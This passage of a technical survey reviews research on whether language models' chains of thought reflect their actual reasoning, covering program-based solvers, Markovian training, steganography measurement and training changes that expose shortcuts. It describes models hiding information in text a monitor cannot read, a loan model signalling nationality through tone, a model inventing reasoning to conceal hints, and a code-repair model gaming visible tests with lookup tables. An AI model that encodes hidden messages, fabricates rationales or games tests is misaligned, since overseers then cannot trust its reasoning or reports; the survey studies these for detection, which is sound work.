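Amonkar and colleagues warned the models not to solve the problem first. Two versions of the warning reduced such solving by about a quarter. GPT-OSS's hardcoded programs fell from 40 to 0 under the first version and to 1 under the second, but its partly fixed programs rose from 11 to 15 under the first and fell to 7 under the second. Some programs now computed the times but still followed an order of visits that the model had chosen in the trace.

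Withholding information worked far better. In the placeholder version, the model reads that Person2 is busy from T4 to T6, and the program receives the actual times only when it runs. The numbering is shuffled, so a higher number doesn't necessarily mean a later time. The model can write the structure of the problem, but it can't put a meeting time into the program because it doesn't know any times.

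The number of tokens used for solving fell from 2,820 per problem to 78, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points (95% interval −0.5 to 5.9). For GPT-OSS on the city-visits task in Python, accuracy rose from 66% to 82%, partly because some of its original programs contained wrong answers taken from their traces. Because this was an intervention, it is good evidence that the models didn't need to solve these problems before writing working programs. However, it covered only two models and two tasks, and Qwen's reasoning became 54% longer, apparently because the model had to allow for values hidden from it.

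Placeholders limit the information available to the encoder, whereas an ordinary bottleneck limits the information available to the predictor. Limiting the encoder's information rules out the constant program, which the solver alone could not do. A model may still make choices among the placeholders, such as visiting Person2 first, so some decisions can enter the program without explanation.

### Questions that don't fit in a program

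Some questions are well suited to a separate solver. In a family-relationship problem from Lyu and colleagues, Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to hospital, and Dorothy's son Vincent joins them. The story contains all the facts needed, so the model writes down the two relationships. The solver then applies the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson, which holds for every family.

Other questions suit a separate solver only in part. If a kitchen robot is asked to throw away a spilled coke and bring something to clean with, a planner can work out the sequence of actions, but the language model has to decide what counts as something to clean with. Classifying the sentiment of a beer review would leave the solver almost nothing to do, since a program that sets `sentiment = "positive"` and returns `sentiment` is equivalent to one that just returns a constant. How well a task suits this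 approach therefore depends on how much work remains between the facts the model writes down and the answer.

Even a logical problem may not fit the chosen language. PDDL couldn't express a numerical condition in one of Amonkar and colleagues' block problems, so the model had to work out the condition's consequences in the trace and write them into the program. The 2025 paper *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes this kind of difficulty more generally, listing information lost in translation, small translation errors that ruin the result, and searches that grow exponentially with the problem.

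*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) relaxes the strict logic when the translation contains errors or the question has no unique answer, and combines the solver with a more flexible language model. This should let the system handle more questions, but wherever the language model can fill a gap or override a statement, the answer no longer follows from the program alone.

### Subquestions in separate contexts

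A looser design keeps the plan but lets a language model carry it out. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes one such design, called factored decomposition. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model writes two subquestions, asking when each band formed. It answers each in a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor the other subquestion, giving 1996 and 2004. A final prompt then presents both subquestions with their answers, and the model chooses "yes". If a subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the model inserts that answer into the subquestion.

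The study compared this method with an ordinary chain of thought and with a version that writes the same kind of subquestions and answers in a single context. It tested an early Anthropic assistant, built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, on 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice tasks.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
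| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to truncation | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy from biased prompts (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

In one kind of biased prompt, the user suggested a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by 21.3 points with a chain of thought and by 9.2 points with separate contexts. In the other kind, the correct answer to every worked example was "A", which made little difference to any of the three methods.

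Writing subquestions in a single context produced most of the extra sensitivity to mistakes, but it made the model more vulnerable to bias. Separate contexts therefore seem to matter mainly for reducing bias, which is plausible because a user's suggestion can't influence a subanswer unless the model copies it into the subquestion. Subquestions may also do better on the mistake test simply because a wrong date for a band could be a more damaging error than one wrong sentence among several.

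The final prompt still includes the original question and its options, so the design is not a bottleneck. If someone changes 1996 to 2006, the model may answer "no", or it may remember when The Shins formed and answer "yes". Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that at this stage the model can ignore subanswers that don't fit its biases. Isolation also creates a problem, because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without the missing context.

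### Entity chains

In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021), the plan is only a list. Before summarising an article, the model writes a chain of the names, dates and numbers that the summary should mention, and then writes the summary with both the chain and the article in view. Someone can edit the chain in between. One version deletes any entity that doesn't occur in the article, to discourage the model from inventing facts. (The paper's "faithfulness" ratings concern agreement with the article, not with the model's reasoning.)

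Suppose the chain for an article about a flood is "Leeds, Tuesday, 40 homes", and an editor deletes "Tuesday". The generator will leave out the day if it follows the chain, but the architecture also lets it take "Tuesday" from the article, so the edit changes the summary only as far as the generator has learned to follow the chain. Even a generator that always followed the chain would have to take what happened to the 40 homes from the article, because the chain doesn't include whether the water reached them. Hiding the article would force the generator to rely on the chain, but the chain would then need to hold much more than names and numbers.

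## Markovian training: answering from the chain of thought alone

Few questions fit into a program, but a language model can reason about almost any question in ordinary English. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, keep the English and hide the question. Their model reads a question, writes a chain of thought up to a fixed length, and then has to predict the answer from that chain alone. (In a Markov process, the next step depends only on the current state and not on anything earlier. Here the chain of thought is the state.)

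One example comes from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the task is to find the difference in their weights. After training, Llama 3.1 8B restates these facts, divides 120 by 10 to get 12, subtracts 12 from 120, and concludes that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more. The predictor receives that reasoning without the question and has to produce 108.

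The encoder and the predictor are the same network, run twice. On the second run, the log probability of the answer is

ln π(ans | CoT) = Σ ln π(ansᵢ | CoT, ans₁ … ansᵢ₋₁),

so the input contains only the chain and the part of the answer written so far. The second run takes no hidden states from the first, which makes the chain a true token channel.

### The reward

For each question, the reward is

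R = ln π(ans | CoT) − ln π′(ans | CoT′).

Here ans is the correct answer from the training data, π is the model in training, and CoT is the chain it generated. π′ is a frozen copy of the original model, and CoT′ is the chain this copy generated for the same question. Suppose the model in training assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.6 given its own chain, and the original model assigns it 0.15 given its own. The reward is then ln(0.6/0.15) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

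The second term corrects for difficulty. On an easy question both models do well, so the trained one gets little reward. This term is the same whichever chain the trained model writes, so it doesn't affect how chains for the same question rank. A chain receives the highest reward when it makes the correct answer certain, regardless of its readability or the quality of its individual steps.

Sampled tokens, like sampled word masks, have no gradient, so Viteri and colleagues use reinforcement learning. The model writes a batch of chains in parallel, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Since the reward also depends on the model's weights θ, its gradient has a second part:

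∇E[R] = E[R ∇ ln u(CoT | q) + ∇ ln π(ans | CoT)],

where u(CoT | q) is the probability of writing the chain after reading question q. The first part teaches the encoder to write more useful chains, and the second teaches the predictor to make better use of them.

In an earlier version under the same title, Viteri, Chatain and colleagues (2024) trained only the encoder and froze the predictor. The encoder therefore had to write text that an unmodified language model could use, much as Lyu's model has to write code that a Python interpreter can run. The 2026 version lacks this safeguard because its encoder and predictor adapt to each other, as Lei's selector and predictor do, and could in principle develop a private code.

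A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 discourages this by lowering the reward as the trained model's distribution over chains moves away from the original model's. For example, if the trained model always writes a word that the original would have written one time in a thousand, the KL divergence grows by ln 1000, or about 6.9, and the reward falls by 0.69. This is about ln 2, so the word is worth writing only if it at least doubles the probability of the correct answer. The penalty keeps the chains close to ordinary prose and makes training less likely to ruin the model's command of language.

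### Accuracy with the question hidden

Viteri and colleagues trained a matched model whose predictor receives both the question and the chain of thought, to measure how hiding the question affects accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 | −6.2 |
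| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 | +1.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 | −13.2 |
| SVAMP (short maths problems) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 | −1.0 |
| Sums of 15 numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | +1.0 |

Viteri and colleagues put the average loss at about 3 to 4 points, which agrees with the table's mean of 3.6. Most of that comes from a 13.2-point loss on MMLU, and the mean loss on the other four tasks is 1.2 points. The confidence intervals on MMLU and GSM8K are about ±2.5 points, so the losses there are probably real. The differences on the other three tasks are within the margin of error.

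Naming one of MMLU's four options takes a single token, so the 150-token chain had room for whichever option the visible-question model chooses. The MMLU loss evidently arose because the trained encoder failed to put the right option into the chain or the predictor failed to use it, not because the chain was too short. A variant of the training that omits a normalisation step reached 62.8% on MMLU, so more than half of the loss may come from the training recipe rather than the bottleneck.

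The large gains over the untrained model also need careful interpretation. Before training, the model scored below the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. On the frog question, it set up the equation 10x = 120 and then ran out of tokens. Given 15 numbers to add, it wrote general advice about addition and didn't add any of them. A good part of what training taught the model was therefore to work directly toward an answer. The model with the question in view improved about as much, so hiding the question can't be the cause of these gains.

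Viteri and colleagues also trained the model to continue Wikipedia articles. The average log probability per token rose from −3.20 to −2.56 with the original text hidden, but only to −2.90 with it visible. A predictor given the original text can ignore it, so the advantage of hiding it presumably comes from some accident of training.

The method also raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K and from 39.8% to 85.0% on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0% to 0.5% on sums of 15 numbers. With one alternative way of averaging rewards, Llama's accuracy collapsed to 0% on both GSM8K and SVAMP, so the results depend a good deal on the details of the training method.

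### Damaging the chain

Viteri and colleagues tested dependence by damaging the chains and measuring how far the log probability of the correct answer fell:

drop = ln π(ans | chain) − ln π(ans | damaged chain).

They damaged the chain of thought in five ways, each at five levels of severity: deleting characters, replacing characters at random, changing digits, cutting text from the beginning, and cutting text from the end. They then compared the drop for the Markovian model with the drop for the matched model, which still had access to the question.

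The Markovian model generally had larger drops, and Viteri and colleagues take this as evidence that it relies more on its chain of thought. On arithmetic, however, the Markovian model was the less sensitive of the two. They found the same reversal in Mistral 7B and regard it as a peculiarity of the task.

Much of the extra fragility, however, follows automatically from removing the question. Suppose two models use an intact chain equally well and each gives the correct option a probability of 0.8, but only the first can also see the question. If the chain is completely destroyed, the first model can still answer from the question and gives the correct option a probability of 0.7, while the second can only guess among four options. The log-probability of the correct option falls by ln(0.8/0.7) ≈ 0.13 for the first model and ln(0.8/0.25) ≈ 1.16 for the second. The second drop is almost nine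 times as large, although both models used the intact chain equally well.

Milder damage has a similar effect, because only the model that sees the question can check an altered number against it.

This may also explain the reversal on arithmetic. An 8-billion-parameter model can't add 15 numbers without intermediate steps, so seeing the question helps little once the chain is damaged. Both models then have to rely on the chain, and the automatic part of the difference disappears. The Markovian chains for these sums also repeat some information. In "524 + 1 = 525. 525 + 66 = 591", the total 525 appears twice, so a predictor can lose one copy and still have the other. If this explanation is right, the arithmetic result is the fairest comparison, and it provides no evidence that Markovian training makes a model rely more on its chain.

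One could separate the two effects by giving both models the same access at test time. If the Markovian model still followed a damaged chain more closely when it could see the question, training would have changed how it uses its reasoning. The 2024 version compares trained and untrained chains for Wikipedia text with equal access, since the original passage is hidden in both cases. Damage reduced performance more with the trained chains. But damage also removes more useful information from a good chain than from a poor one, so the comparison doesn't isolate a change in reliance.

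The experiment is still useful for checking that the bottleneck works as designed, a check Jacovi and Goldberg would insist on. But it can't support the 2024 version's claim that changing the chain "necessarily changes the final prediction". One chain from a trained model reaches "The answer is 761" and then continues with "Spoiler: to solve the problem, just add continuously", and deleting the spoiler need not change the prediction.

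### What fits into 50 tokens

The length limit was 50 tokens on ARC-Challenge, SVAMP and Wikipedia, 100 on GSM8K and 150 on MMLU. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each can carry up to log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. The capacity of the shortest chain is therefore

50 × log₂ 128,000 ≈ 850 bits.

A four-option answer takes 2 bits to encode. Even the shortest chain could hold more than 400 copies of the answer, so the length limit does not stop the encoder from sending it.

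The limit also doesn't stop the encoder from copying a short question. The frog problem is 33 words long and would take up less than half of the 100 tokens allowed. Fifteen numbers below 100 contain about 15 × 6.6 ≈ 100 bits, which even a 50-token chain can easily hold.

Only the Wikipedia task has an input too large for the channel. In the 2024 version, the model reads 200 tokens, writes 50, and has to predict the next 100. At Scarlett's estimate of 1.34 bits per character and roughly four characters per token, 200 tokens of English contain about 1,070 bits, so even a perfect compression of a typical passage wouldn't fit. The model copied as much as it could. Given the opening of an article on apoptosis, a form of cell death, it wrote "Compressed text:" followed by a shortened version of the opening sentences. This is a sensible way to help a predictor continue an article, but the predictor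 still has to work out what comes next.

Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that their argument needs the chain to be shorter than the text the model must predict, since otherwise the model could write the prediction into the chain. The chain is shorter on Wikipedia. For the other tasks, they rely on the model's limited computation. A model does only a fixed amount of work before it writes each token, so it can't solve a hard problem at once and has to write out intermediate steps. They say that in practice their models don't learn to write the answer directly.

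This is convincing for long sums. After training in the 2024 version, Mistral 7B wrote a running total, one addition at a time. In one published example, it gave 609 + 95 as 694 instead of 704, and its final total was 814 instead of 824. The error carried through every later line, as it should if each step depends on the one before, and readers can see where it happened.

The reply gets weaker as questions get easier for the model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested chains of thought by altering one step, cutting off everything after it, and making the model continue. Altering a step had little effect on the answer when the model found the task easy, and much more when it found the task hard. A capable model may already know the answer to a school science question once it has read the question. The Markovian reward then does not discourage it from writing the answer first and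 filling the remaining tokens with plausible reasons.

Even on harder problems, the answer may be settled before the reasoning ends. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the answer after each reasoning step in several families of reasoning models. The probability tended to jump to a high value, often in a single step, and then stay there. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. A Markovian predictor could produce the answer from the shortened chain alone.

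The computation argument has a more basic limit. It explains why the encoder might need the intermediate steps, but the predictor can skip them if the chain also states the result. In the 2024 addition experiments, up to 90% of the chains contained the correct answer word for word. Cutting off the last 10% of the text noticeably hurt performance from early in training, which is consistent with a predictor that relies mainly on the end.

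The encoder has access to the question when it writes each token. When it writes "the largest frog weighs 108 more pounds", the 108 may come from the subtraction just before it or straight from the question, as in an ordinary chain of thought. Testing whether the stated result depends on the steps before it would still require experiments like those of Lanham and colleagues. A stricter test of the steps would delete every statement of the final result and check whether the predictor could still work it out.

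### Could the text hold a private code?

A chain with 850 bits of capacity can also carry information that no human reader would notice. Viteri and colleagues argue that the KL penalty and the natural tendencies of gradient descent discourage this.

The penalty alone is rather weak protection. To convey b bits about the answer, the encoder has to move at least b ln 2 away from the original model's distribution, and it need not move further if its code is efficient. Those bits can raise the log probability of the answer by up to b ln 2. With a weight of 0.1, the possible gain is thus ten times the smallest possible penalty. For a choice among four equally likely options, the gain is up to 1.39 and the penalty could be as low as 0.14. The penalty does discourage a clumsy or conspicuous code, but it would do little to discourage a subtle one.

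The argument from gradient descent is more plausible. Plain English is useful to the predictor from the start of training, while a private code is useless until the encoder and the predictor have both learned it. But this only suggests that a code would take longer to appear. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in related work by Farquhar and colleagues, a model first learned a signal that any reader could pick up. After many more steps of reinforcement learning, it switched to one that gave it an advantage over an untrained copy.

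Viteri and colleagues looked for evidence of a private code by testing whether other models could use the chains. They measured how well Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 could predict GSM8K answers from chains that Llama wrote at different stages of training. These models predicted the answers better from chains written later in training. Llama also got better at predicting Wikipedia text from Mistral's chains, and its improvement tracked Mistral's own.

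These results rule out the worst case, in which only the trained model can get anything useful from the text. The other models were not part of the training, so they could not have learned a convention from it. GPT-2 is especially strong evidence because it dates from 2019 and is much too weak to decipher anything complicated.

For the same reason, GPT-2's success is only weak evidence about the reasoning. A model that can barely do arithmetic can still copy 108 from "the largest frog weighs 108 more pounds". A chain containing only the final answer would pass the transfer test perfectly. Testing whether the *steps* transfer would again require removing the stated answer first.

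The tests also can't rule out a code that exists alongside the readable content. If the trained model gets 80% of answers right from its chains and another model gets 70% from the same chains, the second model clearly finds most of what it needs in them. The remaining 10 points might come from hidden information, or the second model might just be worse at maths. The tests also wouldn't detect hidden information about something other than the answer, because they measure only the answer. Language models learn from much the same text, so they may share associations that a person wouldn't recognise. Viteri and colleagues suggest asking people to predict the answers from the chains, but left that study for later because of its cost.

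### The gap between a receiver and an outside reader

Anwar and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a measurement. They compare the receiver, for which the text is useful, with the Sentinel, a trusted outside reader of similar ability that doesn't know any private convention. In a Markovian system, the receiver would be the trained predictor, and the original model would be an obvious choice for the Sentinel.

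They start from usable information, in the sense of Xu and colleagues, but replace log probability with any score the investigator cares about, such as accuracy. Let Y be the correct answer, X whatever the reader already has, and Z the text. If U_V(Y | X) is the best average score that any reader in class V can reach, then the text is worth

I_V(Z → Y | X) = U_V(Y | X, Z) − U_V(Y | X)

to that class. The gap is the difference between its worth to the two readers:

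Δ = I_receiver − I_outside.

Dividing the gap by I_receiver gives a normalised gap of 1 − I_outside / I_receiver. When both the gap and I_receiver are positive, this is the fraction of the text's value to the receiver that the outside reader can't get.

Suppose both readers answer four-option questions with the question hidden, so that each is right 25% of the time without the chain. With the chain, the receiver is right 80% of the time and the outside reader 69%. The chain therefore raises the receiver's accuracy by 55 points and the outside reader's by 44. The gap is 11 points and the normalised gap is 11/55, or 0.2, meaning that the outside reader misses a fifth of the receiver's gain.

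Subtracting each reader's score without the text matters most when the readers differ in ability. Suppose that both readers see the question, and that the chain raises a weak outside reader's accuracy from 30% to 70% and the receiver's from 60% to 80%. The receiver still gives more correct answers, but it gained only 20 points from the chain while the outside reader gained 40, so the gap is −20. Anwar and colleagues observed negative gaps when they paired a 14-billion-parameter receiver with a 3-billion-parameter outside reader and left the text mostly legible.

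They checked the measure on models trained to use private conventions while tracking a tossed coin. One such receiver gained 52 points from the text. An outside reader that knew part of the convention gained 37 points, for a normalised gap of 0.29. The gap was 0.92 for a reader that knew none of it and about zero for an identical copy of the receiver. Giving an outside reader more time to think reduced the gap, as expected if the reader can partly work out the convention.

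A bottleneck can leak even when the gap is zero. In another of their experiments, a model summarised loan applications and then decided each one from the summary alone. The training data favoured one nationality, and training penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the summary's tone and reached about 90% accuracy. The legitimate rule, that income should exceed expenses, gets only 70%.

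With the nationality blacked out, the receiver and the outside reader could each predict the decision from the summary about 88% of the time. The outside reader gained more from the summary than the receiver did, so the gap was negative. That is the right result for this measure, because any capable reader could pick up on the tone. But neither reader could recover the applicant's nationality from the summary. Someone reading it would not have learned the real reason for the decision, even though the decision depended entirely on the channel and there was no private code.

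An investigator can use the measure only if they can intercept the text, show it to both readers and score their responses safely. The text must also affect those responses during the test. Markovian chains easily meet these conditions because the predictor already works from a short text. The investigator also has to choose the right task, because the gap between the readers can be zero when they predict the answer and large on another task.

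The gap is hard to estimate because it is defined by the best that each class of reader can do, whereas an experiment only measures how well particular models do with particular prompts. The estimate will be too large if the outside reader does worse than it could, and too small if the receiver does, perhaps on purpose. A positive gap may also just mean that the receiver is more capable than the outside reader. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several outside readers, since a gap that persists even with very capable ones is better evidence of hidden information. They also suggest using people as outside readers, which would connect the measure to the human study that Viteri and colleagues postponed.

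Neither transfer nor a zero gap would show that the chain describes what the model did internally. Viteri and colleagues aim for "*informativeness* in place of full-blown faithfulness". They require the chain to be enough to get the answer from, but leave open how closely it matches the computation that produced it.

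## Restricting and measuring the direct path from question to answer

Hiding the question from the predictor closes the direct path, but it lowered Llama's accuracy on exam questions by 13 points. Jia and colleagues let the model see the question whenever it is in use. They measure how much the question influences the answer directly, rather than through the chain of thought, and change the training to weaken that influence. Nothing in the trained model blocks the direct path, so this isn't a bottleneck, and researchers still have to test whether an answer depends on the chain.

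### Measuring the two routes

Their measures correspond to sufficiency, completeness and necessity, again with P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. For sufficiency they use the answer entropy

Suff = H_q(A | C),

where q is a reference model, a language model other than the one that wrote the chain. Suppose q reads the chain and gives the four options of a question the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The entropy is about 0.24 bits, compared with 2 bits if the chain leaves q guessing. As with other scores from an outside reader, a low value doesn't show that the original model used the chain. It also means only that q is confident, perhaps in a different answer from the one the model gave.

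For completeness and necessity, they compare the model's normal answer distribution with the one it produces when they block part of its attention:

KL-DE = KL[p(A|P,C) ‖ p(A|C)],

KL-Nec = KL[p(A|P,C) ‖ p(A|P)].

DE stands for direct effect. Blocking attention from the answer positions to the prompt gives p(A|C), and blocking their attention to the chain gives p(A|P). A large KL-DE suggests that the answer draws on the prompt directly, and a large KL-Nec suggests that it draws on the chain.

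The last pair of measures uses gradients. If L_A is the loss on the answer and eₜ is the vector for token t, then

gₜ = ‖∂L_A/∂eₜ‖

is the sensitivity of that loss to a tiny change in the vector. The measures are the prompt's and the chain's shares of the total:

Grad-DE = Σ gₜ over P / Σ gₜ over P, C and A,

Grad-Nec = Σ gₜ over C / Σ gₜ over P, C and A.

If the totals are 2 for the prompt, 5 for the chain and 3 for the answer's own tokens, Grad-DE is 0.2 and Grad-Nec is 0.5. Because the totals are sums, both scores depend on length. A chain twice as long with the same average sensitivity would raise Grad-Nec to 0.67 and lower Grad-DE to 0.13, even if the model used the prompt as before.

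### Written text or internal states

The mask, as the paper defines it, blocks attention only from answer positions to prompt positions. Information about the prompt can still reach the answer through the chain's hidden states, although the notation p(A|C) suggests a predictor that uses only the chain's text.

Suppose the prompt contains the hint "47" and the chain never mentions it. The hidden state at a full stop in the chain could still carry the number. The model would then answer 47 with or without the mask, and KL-DE would be close to zero, a perfect score for completeness, even though the chain's text omits the hint. Running the model afresh on that text, as in Markovian training, would expose the omission.

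KL-Nec doesn't have the same gap. The prompt comes before the chain and can't attend to it, so blocking the answer's attention to the chain removes the chain's influence entirely.

Jia and colleagues calculate the gradients with full attention and with the words of the chain fixed. The gradient at a prompt token therefore includes both the prompt's direct influence on the answer and its influence through the chain's hidden states, which the mask does not block. It excludes the prompt's effect on which words the model wrote. This is the right division for testing whether the answer depends on the *text*, because both included kinds of influence bypass the text. But the name "direct effect" is misleading, since Grad-DE may not fall to zero when the answer's attention to the prompt is blocked. Gradients also describe only tiny changes, and replacing a whole word may have quite a different effect.

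### Two models as a test of the measures

To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues added hints to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and kept the cases in which the hint changed a model's answer. Four recent GPT and Claude models judged whether the chain acknowledged the hint's influence. The chain did so in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, so a good measure should rank Qwen as the more faithful model.

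Answer entropy, Grad-DE and Grad-Nec all clearly separated Qwen from DeepSeek in the right direction. KL-Nec also separated them clearly, but in the wrong direction, because blocking the reasoning chain changed Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's.

This is weak evidence for the successful measures. With only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank them correctly half the time. The two gradient measures also share a denominator, so their results aren't independent. All the differences are statistically significant, but this shows only that the two models differ on each measure, which could be because of their size, their training or the length of their chains. Testing the same two models on more questions wouldn't help. Comparing answers within a model would be more convincing. For example, DeepSeek failed to acknowledge the hint in 45.7% of its cases, and if Grad-DE works,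 it should be higher in those cases than in the rest.

Jia and colleagues conclude from the reversed result that KL-Nec is biased and unreliable on its own. But it may have measured something different from what the judges assessed. A model can openly say that it is following the hint and still copy the hint straight from the prompt. Blocking its chain would then leave the answer unchanged, and a low KL-Nec would be correct. Discarding the measure whose results conflicted with the judges' assessments also makes the comparison a weaker test of the remaining measures.

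Conversely, a chain can be sufficient, complete and necessary and still misstate why the model gave its answer. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, trained a small Gemma 3 model to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. The model was right 98% of the time with hints and 38% without, and it invented plausible reasoning for its answers. If this reasoning argues for the hinted option and the model then follows the argument, the hint affects the answer only through the chain, which doesn't mention the hint.

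The KL measures have another weakness when a model is very confident. After training on a code-repair task, KL-DE rose and fell with the entropy of the model's answers and had no simple relation to shortcuts. In an invented example with two possible answers, if masking lowers an answer's probability from 99% to 1%, the KL divergence is about 4.5. If the probability falls from 99.99% to 0.01%, it is about 9.2. The answer flips in both cases, but the model's greater confidence in the second roughly doubles the score. Grad-DE changed more smoothly, probably in part because dividing by the total cancels any overall shrinkage of the gradients. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradient measures.

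They also tried replacing the model with the reference model q in the KL measures, which makes it possible to study a model whose weights are private. The necessity score then mostly depends on q. If q can solve the problem from the prompt alone, the score will be low even when the original model needed its chain.

### Four changes to the training update

All four changes apply to GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that, like Markovian training, samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Jia and colleagues change only the last stage, which recalculates the probability of every token in the saved responses and adjusts the network's weights. The model still writes its responses with full access to the prompt, and the reward does not depend on what the chain contains.

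With the *update mask*, the answer can't attend to the prompt while the update recalculates its probability. If zᵢⱼ is the attention score from position i to position j,

zᵢⱼ ← −∞ for i in A and j in P,

which gives those links a weight of zero. The model then learns to make good answers probable without looking at the prompt directly. One drawback is that the update evaluates the model under different conditions from those in which it wrote the responses.

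The *gradient mask* avoids this by leaving the calculation alone and blocking only the learning signal:

z̃ᵢⱼ = sg(Gᵢⱼzᵢⱼ) + (1 − Gᵢⱼ)zᵢⱼ.

Here G is 1 for links from the answer to the prompt and 0 elsewhere, and sg keeps a value but stops gradients from passing through it. The predictions are the same as usual, but training can't directly strengthen those links.

*Chain-only gradients* restrict which positions in the text can teach the network anything. In a layer with input X, weights W and output Y,

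Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b,

where m is 1 at chain positions and 0 at all others. The output is again unchanged, but the weights learn only from their use in the chain. Every position uses the same weights, so whatever they learn there also affects how the model reads prompts and writes answers.

The *adversarial perturbation*, which the paper calls FACT, makes the prompt less dependable. It adds a small distortion to the prompt's vectors,

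δ* = ε · sign(∇L),

chosen to increase the training loss L, and then carries out the update with the distortion in place. Relying on fine details of the prompt becomes costly, while the words of the chain stay intact.

These methods differ in how they treat hidden states. The update mask still lets the chain's hidden states carry the hint, and chain-only gradients concentrate training on those states. Either method could in principle teach a model to pass the hint through them without writing it down. In the code and arithmetic experiments, the adversarial method distorts the prompt at the input layer. Because the chain's states attend to the prompt, the distortion affects them too, and only the written words remain undistorted.

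### Arithmetic with a hint that is usually right

In the first experiment, Gemma 3 1B learned multiplication and division from prompts that included the professor's hint, which was correct 75% of the time. A model that always copied the hint would therefore be 75% accurate, and most of the trained models levelled off near that figure. Under ordinary training, the model followed wrong hints increasingly often but seldom mentioned them. With each of the four changes, the model mentioned the hint in its chains much more often. Chain-only gradients gave substantially higher accuracy than any other method on problems with a wrong hint, so they also reduced the model's reliance on the hint.

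The mention rate is a rather loose measure because it counts any chain that contains the hinted number. When the hint is right, a chain that works out the answer properly also contains that number, even if the professor had no influence.

A better test edited the hint. Jia and colleagues flipped its sign, doubled it or replaced it with a random number, either in the prompt or in the chain, and measured how far each edit shifted the answer distribution:

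(KL_chain − KL_prompt) / (KL_chain + KL_prompt).

If editing the chain causes a shift of 0.3 and editing the prompt causes a shift of 0.9, the score is −0.5. The score became increasingly negative under ordinary training. It stayed near or above zero with either mask or with chain-only gradients, while the adversarial method improved it less consistently. These results are the study's best evidence that the changes made answers depend more on the chain, because they come from an intervention. But a score near zero means editing the prompt still shifts the answer about as much as editing the chain does.

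The gradient measures also improved, most clearly for chain-only gradients. This is weaker evidence, because several of the training changes act directly on the gradients or attention links that these measures reflect.

### Code repair and visible cheating

In the second experiment, Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters received a buggy program and a few tests, and were rewarded during training for passing those tests. With every training method, both models soon passed nearly all of the visible tests. But the 4-billion-parameter model passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. Instead of repairing the program, it had learned to write a lookup table that returned the expected outputs for the visible test inputs.

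None of the four changes stopped this shortcut, but the update mask, the adversarial method and especially chain-only gradients made the chain reveal the lookup table much more often. The chain almost never revealed it under ordinary training, and the gradient mask was no better. The same pattern appeared in the larger model and in a separate check where a language model judged whether the chain disclosed the strategy.

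In one published example, models must write a program that reports whether a small grid appears inside a larger one. The prompt forbids a lookup table, but all four models shown write one. The ordinarily trained model's chain of thought repeats generic remarks about empty input and other edge cases and does not include the test values. The other three chains contain the lookup table, introduced as a corrected version of the program.

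So these chains contain the shortcut without labeling it as one. The main measure counts them as disclosing it because it checks whether the chain contains lookup code. That would be enough for a monitor that can read code. But a chain that contains a finished draft of the answer is close to the channel that carries only a verdict. Once the model copies its draft, the answer automatically has low entropy and depends strongly on the chain.

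### Wrong hints that the model never trained on

The third experiment tested whether the effect carries over when hints appear only at test time. Qwen2.5-7B was trained without hints on DAPO-Math, a set of maths problems, and then tested on 1,000 held-out problems with wrong hints. The experiment compared only ordinary training and chain-only gradients, because responses could run to 10,000 tokens and the two attention masks don't work with the fast attention software that such long texts need.

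The two models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. Under ordinary training, however, mentions of the hints the model followed became less and less frequent. With chain-only gradients, the rate of explicit acknowledgement held steady, and the rate of implicit mentions rose to about 90%.

The 90% may be weak evidence of disclosure. If an implicit mention means that the hinted number appears in the chain, as it did for arithmetic, then a chain qualifies by stating the hinted answer as its conclusion. The steady rate of explicit acknowledgement is more persuasive, particularly because training never rewarded it. This method would not help a developer who wanted the model to *resist* wrong hints.

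### Dependence beyond the supporting steps

These measures treat the chain as a single block. Liu and colleagues, in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, instead examine how each step depends on the steps before it. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the chain and identifies σ(Aᵢ), the smallest set of earlier steps that supports step Aᵢ. The step's total dependence on what came before then splits in two, given the question q:

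I(Aᵢ; all earlier steps | q) = I(Aᵢ; σ(Aᵢ) | q) + I(Aᵢ; other earlier steps | q, σ(Aᵢ)).

The first term is dependence that the stated support explains, and the second is the hidden dependence that a Python program rules out by construction.

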